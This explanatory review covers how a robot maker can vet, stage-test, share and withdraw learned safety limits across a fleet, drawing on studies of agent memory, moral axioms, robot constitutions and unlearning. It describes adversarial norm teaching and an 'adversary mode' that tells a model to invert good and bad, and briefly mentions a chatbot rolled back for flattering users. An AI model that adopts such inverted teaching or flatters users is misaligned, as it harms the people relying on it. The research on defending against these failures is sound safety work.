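A robot maker can stop some mistaken limits before they reach the fleet. It can choose carefully which corrections to store as rules, check each new limit against principles that no teaching may override, and test the limit on the robots that will receive it. Some mistakes will still get through, so the maker also needs a way to withdraw a limit. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from software agents rather than robots.

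### Deciding what to store

Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built DiscernMem, a memory system for teams of software agents that answer questions, write code and solve planning puzzles. After a task, a language model can propose one rule for each agent, but only if all of these are true:

- The agent made an identifiable decision, check or revision.
- Something observable, such as a result or a piece of feedback, connects that decision to progress or to avoiding an error.
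- The rule is still useful without the names, numbers and wording of the original task.

Hao and colleagues also instruct the model not to store a lesson from a score alone or an unexplained failure. A robot that followed the same standard would log an unexplained stop but wouldn't turn it into a rule until someone explained it or later corrections revealed the cause. The last condition must be applied carefully to limits, because a detail such as the "full" in "full mug" may be part of the rule.

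The store should also record whether a person agreed to the rule. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two personal software agents had stored proposals that the user never answered. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals appeared as confirmed facts. If a tea robot announces that it will avoid all electronics from now on and the user doesn't answer, a store like theirs would probably list the ban as the user's wish.

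A new rule in DiscernMem starts as provisional. The agents can use it, but the system also measures its effect by running a task twice, once with only that rule and once with no stored rules. The rule becomes active if, across at least two other tasks, it raises the average score and lowers no score. The system retires a provisional rule that repeatedly does harm and never helps, or one that changes the agents' behaviour on five tasks without changing any score. At the end of the experiments, only 6% to 15% of the rules were active.

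This procedure suits skills better than limits. A detour round a laptop usually doesn't change the outcome of a delivery, so a robot that scored only the delivery could drop the laptop rule after five uneventful detours. To test a limit this way, the maker has to include the harm in the score and choose tasks where the harm could happen. As Hao and colleagues acknowledge, the replays also require tasks that the system can repeat and score automatically, which excludes irreversible actions.

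When a rule does harm, DiscernMem tries to determine whether the rule is faulty or the agents used it outside its scope. In one planning puzzle, a rule allowed an agent to drop a ball only if the target location was "reachable and valid". The puzzle gave no information about whether locations met this condition, so the agent kept picking up and dropping the same ball. DiscernMem deleted the condition. In another case, a rule about films with several directors led an agent to reject the correct name of a film's composer. The rule was fine for questions about directors, so DiscernMem kept its wording.

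Before it changes a rule, the system tests the new wording on the task that went wrong and on a few earlier ones. Without these tests, scores fell from 29.2 to 26.3 out of 100 on planning and from 81.4 to 79.5 on code. Each score comes from a single run, and the planning test had only 60 puzzles, so the evidence for a benefit is tentative. The system never removes an exception once it has added one. If it wrongly concluded that the laptop rule didn't apply in kitchens, no later success with the rule could reverse that.

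A rule that passes such tests may still be unfit to share. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that local success is evidence that an update is useful, but does not justify using it more widely.

### Principles that teaching can't override

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) tested whether a few fixed principles can protect a system from bad teaching. Their program learns norms from what people tell it and combines the evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, as Pepper did. They gave one version five moral axioms. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and hindering their access to resources. The fifth requires helping others.

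The program checks whether an axiom covers the case. For example, its database contains the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it. An axiom forbids harming an agent, and any more specific form of a forbidden act is also forbidden, so the program concludes that kicking a dog is forbidden. This conclusion overrides whatever people have taught it, however often they repeat the lesson.

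The researchers then taught both versions the norms of an "Inverted World", in which they had reversed every label, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers were both obligatory. A good learner should accept the new table manners and reject the violence.

| Kind of norm | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral prohibitions | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
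| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The one convention that the axioms wrongly blocked was talking back to a teacher, which the database linked to harm.

The perfect score on prohibitions suggests that the axioms can help catch limits that are too lax. They would block a lesson that robots may carry hot tea over a child, as long as the database linked spilled tea to burns. They offer much less protection against limits that are too strict. The program couldn't reject "you should not help someone that is injured", because it can't derive particular duties from a general duty to help. A needless ban on carrying tea past lamps probably wouldn't conflict with any axiom.

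Robot constitutions serve a similar purpose, using rules written in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rules from pictures of imagined dangers in homes and offices. The researchers then measured how often a model applying the rules agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. In an adversary mode, they also told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad while still obeying its constitution.

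A language model improved the rules through a process called auto-amending. It invented a situation in which a rule gave a bad result, rewrote the rule to handle that situation, and repeated the process. For instance, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

| Constitution | Agreement, normal mode | Agreement, adversary mode | Average |
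| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, 10 rounds of amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, 5 rounds of amendments | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, 10 rounds of amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Amendments improved the generated rules a lot but made Asimov's laws worse, so a maker has to test each new version. In normal mode, the model scored only four percentage points higher with the constitution that had the best average than it did with no constitution. This comparison is rough because the model answered a slightly different question when it had no constitution. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far behind current models.

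Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before anyone uses it. The constitution with the best average score is about 300,000 characters long, roughly a short novel, and few people would check it closely. A much shorter one, at 12,545 characters, scored 82.3%. Even a carefully reviewed rule needs sensible interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule about fragile items.

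A maker with an existing constitution also has to decide whether to add a new limit to it. The researchers used a merging step that adds a rule only if the list doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. Before any amendments, 128 rules chosen this way scored 74.5%, compared with 77.9% for 128 rules picked at random, so this step can't yet replace a human reviewer.

### What should travel with a limit

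A limit can satisfy every principle and still be wrong for another robot. *When Human Corrections Travel* (Subbaraju, Zaland and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example of three robots that insert panels. A person guides robot A away from someone's hand. Robot B completes many easy insertions and receives only reports of success. Robot C has a different gripper and works at a different height. Someone asks it to slow down, which could be a preference or a necessary limit on contact.

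Federated averaging could combine these lessons into a policy that inserts panels better on average. But it could also weaken robot A's avoidance of hands, or pass robot C's timing to a robot for which it is unsafe. The three robots' updates have the same format and task label, so the maker could not see either problem from the updates alone.

Subbaraju and colleagues therefore propose recording each update's source, context and uncertainty. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also propose that robots record who set a safety requirement and what evidence can justify lifting it. A combined record for the tea robot might look like this.

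| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Who set the limit, and how | The owner of one home, with a push and the words "not over the computer" |
| What it protects | The laptop, from spilled tea |
| Change in behaviour | Keep a full mug at least 30 cm from an open laptop |
| What is uncertain | Whether closed laptops and phones count |
| What leaves the home | The rule and this record, but no video |
| Test for the receiving robot | Carry a full mug of water past a dummy laptop |
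| Who or what can end it | The owner, or a failed test on the receiving robot |

The record could prevent some of the errors described earlier, such as losing the word "full" or applying one family's rule in every home. It could also stop a guest from cancelling the owner's rule. The robot that learned ownership norms accepted any claim of ownership, whereas Tsai and colleagues would have a robot carry out a guest's request only within the owner's rules.

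### Testing on the receiving robot

Subbaraju and colleagues want each receiving robot to compare the update with its current policy, starting both from the same situations. The comparison should cover task success, contact forces, how the robot supports a load and how it responds to interruptions. Some of this can be tested in simulation, but simulations miss some physical effects and human reactions, so supervised physical trials may also be necessary. The maker should look at the worst-affected robot as well as the average. If the evidence is weak, the maker can reasonably withhold the update.

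An experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite shows why a robot's own load matters. A Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller did not account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5 degrees. A rule to stop as fast as possible near people could therefore suit a robot with an empty tray but cause one carrying tea to scald someone.

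Both papers set out positions and report no experiments of their own. Nobody has yet shown that records and receiver tests make shared corrections safer. Subbaraju and colleagues say the case for their restrictions would be weaker if ordinary averaging preserved rare protective behaviour on every receiving robot, with similar privacy and human effort.

### How many trials a test needs

If a robot has a probability p of causing harm in each independent trial, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution for medical trials:

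p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a spill rate of 1 in 1,000, the maker needs about 3,000 deliveries without a spill. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours of robot time. If one spill happens, the maker needs about 4,750 deliveries in total to reach the same bound. The 120 trials of each phone-packing policy could at best have ruled out a rate above 2.5%.

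*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because researchers recorded no adverse events, and advises asking how thoroughly they looked. If observers miss half of a robot's spills, the bound doubles. They also have to count spills, not only breaches of the learned limit, because a robot can obey a limit that is too lax and still spill tea.

The trials also need to resemble the homes where the robots will work. The maker learns little about desks with two laptops from three thousand deliveries past the same laptop. The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If the maker divides 3,000 trials among ten kinds of home, each kind gets 300 trials and a looser bound of 1 in 100.

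A spill rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a fleet. If 10,000 robots each carry tea past a laptop five times a day, that rate means 50 spills a day. Showing that the fleet would average less than one spill a day would take about 150,000 trials, far more than most laboratories could run.

### Releasing a limit in stages

The maker can get many more trials by releasing the limit to a few robots first and expanding the group if nothing goes wrong. The table assumes five passes per robot per day, one week per stage, and a faulty limit that leads to a spill in 1 of every 1,000 passes.

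| Robots with the limit | Passes in a week | Upper bound if nothing spills | Expected spills with the faulty limit | Chance of at least one spill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 350 | 1 in 117 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 100 | 3,500 | 1 in 1,167 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 1 in 11,667 | 35 | Almost 100% |

If the maker stops after the first week with a spill, the faulty limit causes about 3.6 spills on average. Releasing it to all 10,000 robots at once would cause about 50 spills on the first day.

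However, robots waiting for the limit don't have its protection. If a robot without any laptop rule spills tea in 1 of every 500 passes, the waiting robots would cause almost 100 spills a day, about twice as many as the whole fleet would cause with the faulty limit. Staging therefore makes most sense when an update relaxes or replaces a limit that already works, or when the new limit could create a new danger, such as a detour over a sleeping child.

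Robots still waiting for the limit are also useful for comparison, because they still make the safe trips past lamps that a needless ban would prevent. The maker needs to measure spills and detours directly instead of counting complaints. Drug-safety guidance similarly advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

### Deleting a rule and its copies

The quickest way to withdraw a bad update is to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with its flattering chatbot. This also discards anything useful that came with the update, and it is possible only if the maker kept a working earlier version. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. None reported how well recovery worked or what resources it used.

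If the limit is a written rule, the maker can delete just that rule from every robot. This is simple unless a robot has also stored it in another form. One robot may have merged "no tea above laptops" into a summary of desk rules, and another may have saved a delivery route that avoids the desk. Deleting the original rule would leave the summary and the route unchanged.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measured this problem in software agents. After a source became invalid, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items in use. The researchers' method uses a record of what each item came from to take everything derived from the invalid source out of use. It then rebuilds what it can from valid material and restores only the items that pass tests. With complete records, no invalid item stayed in use. But even when the researchers attempted every repair,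 fewer than half of the items that seemed repairable passed the tests, so withdrawing one rule can remove a lot of other material.

Gaps in the records quickly undo this protection. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide a copy and everything derived from it. If 1% of links are missing, a copy 20 rewrites away from the original has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one missing link between them.

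Searching for the rule's wording is a poor substitute for such records. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) quarantines an unsupported derived memory only if it still contains a specific item from the faulty memory, such as a number, date or identifier. A search like this would find "stay 30 cm from laptops" but could miss "keep well clear of laptops".

Some copies of a withdrawn limit can stay. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) points out that a conclusion may have had more than one sufficient reason. If a robot keeps tea off a desk because of a laptop and also because of a child's drawings, the drawings still justify the ban after the maker withdraws the laptop rule.

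### Removing a limit from trained weights

Engineers cannot delete a limit that the fleet learned through training as they would delete a line from a list of rules. The reliable remedy is to retrain the policy without the bad data, but this takes a lot of computing. Engineers can instead use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to suppress one behaviour. In the *MEMOREPAIR* experiments, retraining a language model took 8.4 times as much computing as the least demanding unlearning method. The retrained model passed 92.5% of the validation checks, compared with 84.9% for that unlearning method.

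Those experiments also showed that correcting only the weights or only the written copies isn't enough. When the researchers changed the weights but left the copies, agents still used invalid information in 83.4% of cases. When they withdrew the copies but left the weights, the invalid information was no longer visible in the store, but the model retained almost all of it. A robot maker with both a rule store and a trained policy therefore has to correct both.

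Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, applied unlearning to robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. Their method uses three sets of examples:

- behaviour that the policy should forget
- behaviour that it should keep
- similar cases near the boundary that must stay intact

Training makes the policy worse at reproducing the first set while keeping its performance on the other two steady. To withdraw a ban on passing lamps, engineers would put detours round lamps in the first set and detours round laptops in the third. If they left out the laptop detours, the policy might also lose its limit on passing laptops, which they want to keep.

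On recorded robot data, the method scored 93 out of 100 for forgetting, and the policy's task success rate was 78%. A cruder method that only pushed the policy away from the unwanted behaviour had the same forgetting score, but a task success rate of 40%. The safety violation rate was 5% with both methods. Forgotten behaviour can also return after engineers compress a policy to run on a robot's own computer. The first method reduced this but didn't eliminate it, and Ranjan and Polyzou don't claim certified erasure.

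The maker therefore has to test the policy again after unlearning, in the compressed form that the robots will use. It takes another 3,000 trials to show that the old behaviour now occurs less than once in 1,000. The changes are stored in small added sets of weights, so engineers can remove them if the unlearning goes wrong.

### When the safeguards get in the way

Every check can also reject a limit that other robots need. If each of three checks before release wrongly rejects 10% of good limits, and the errors are independent, about 27% of good limits never reach the fleet. Rare limits are especially likely to be rejected because there is little evidence for them. For example, a family's ban on hot drinks near a toddler may rest on two corrections, and most test homes have no toddler.

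Withholding a limit can also be risky, because the other robots will keep doing what they did before, which may include carrying tea over laptops. The maker should therefore count the good limits that its tests reject as well as the bad ones that they accept. Subbaraju and colleagues agree that a test that rejects nearly everything would remove the reason for sharing limits.

Sharing a correction about a child's medical equipment could prevent a serious injury elsewhere, but it could also reveal a lot about the family. If the maker blurs the details to protect their privacy, the correction may no longer convey the limit. The maker might keep such a correction in the home, or ask the family which part of it they are willing to share.

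Some federated learning systems hide each home's update and let the server see only the combined result. This protects families' privacy, but it can also hide a faulty robot or someone deliberately sending harmful updates. Tests on the receiving robots can still detect the resulting behaviour, but not its source. If the maker doesn't know which home sent the harmful update, it can't remove only that home's influence and may have to restore an older policy for the whole fleet.
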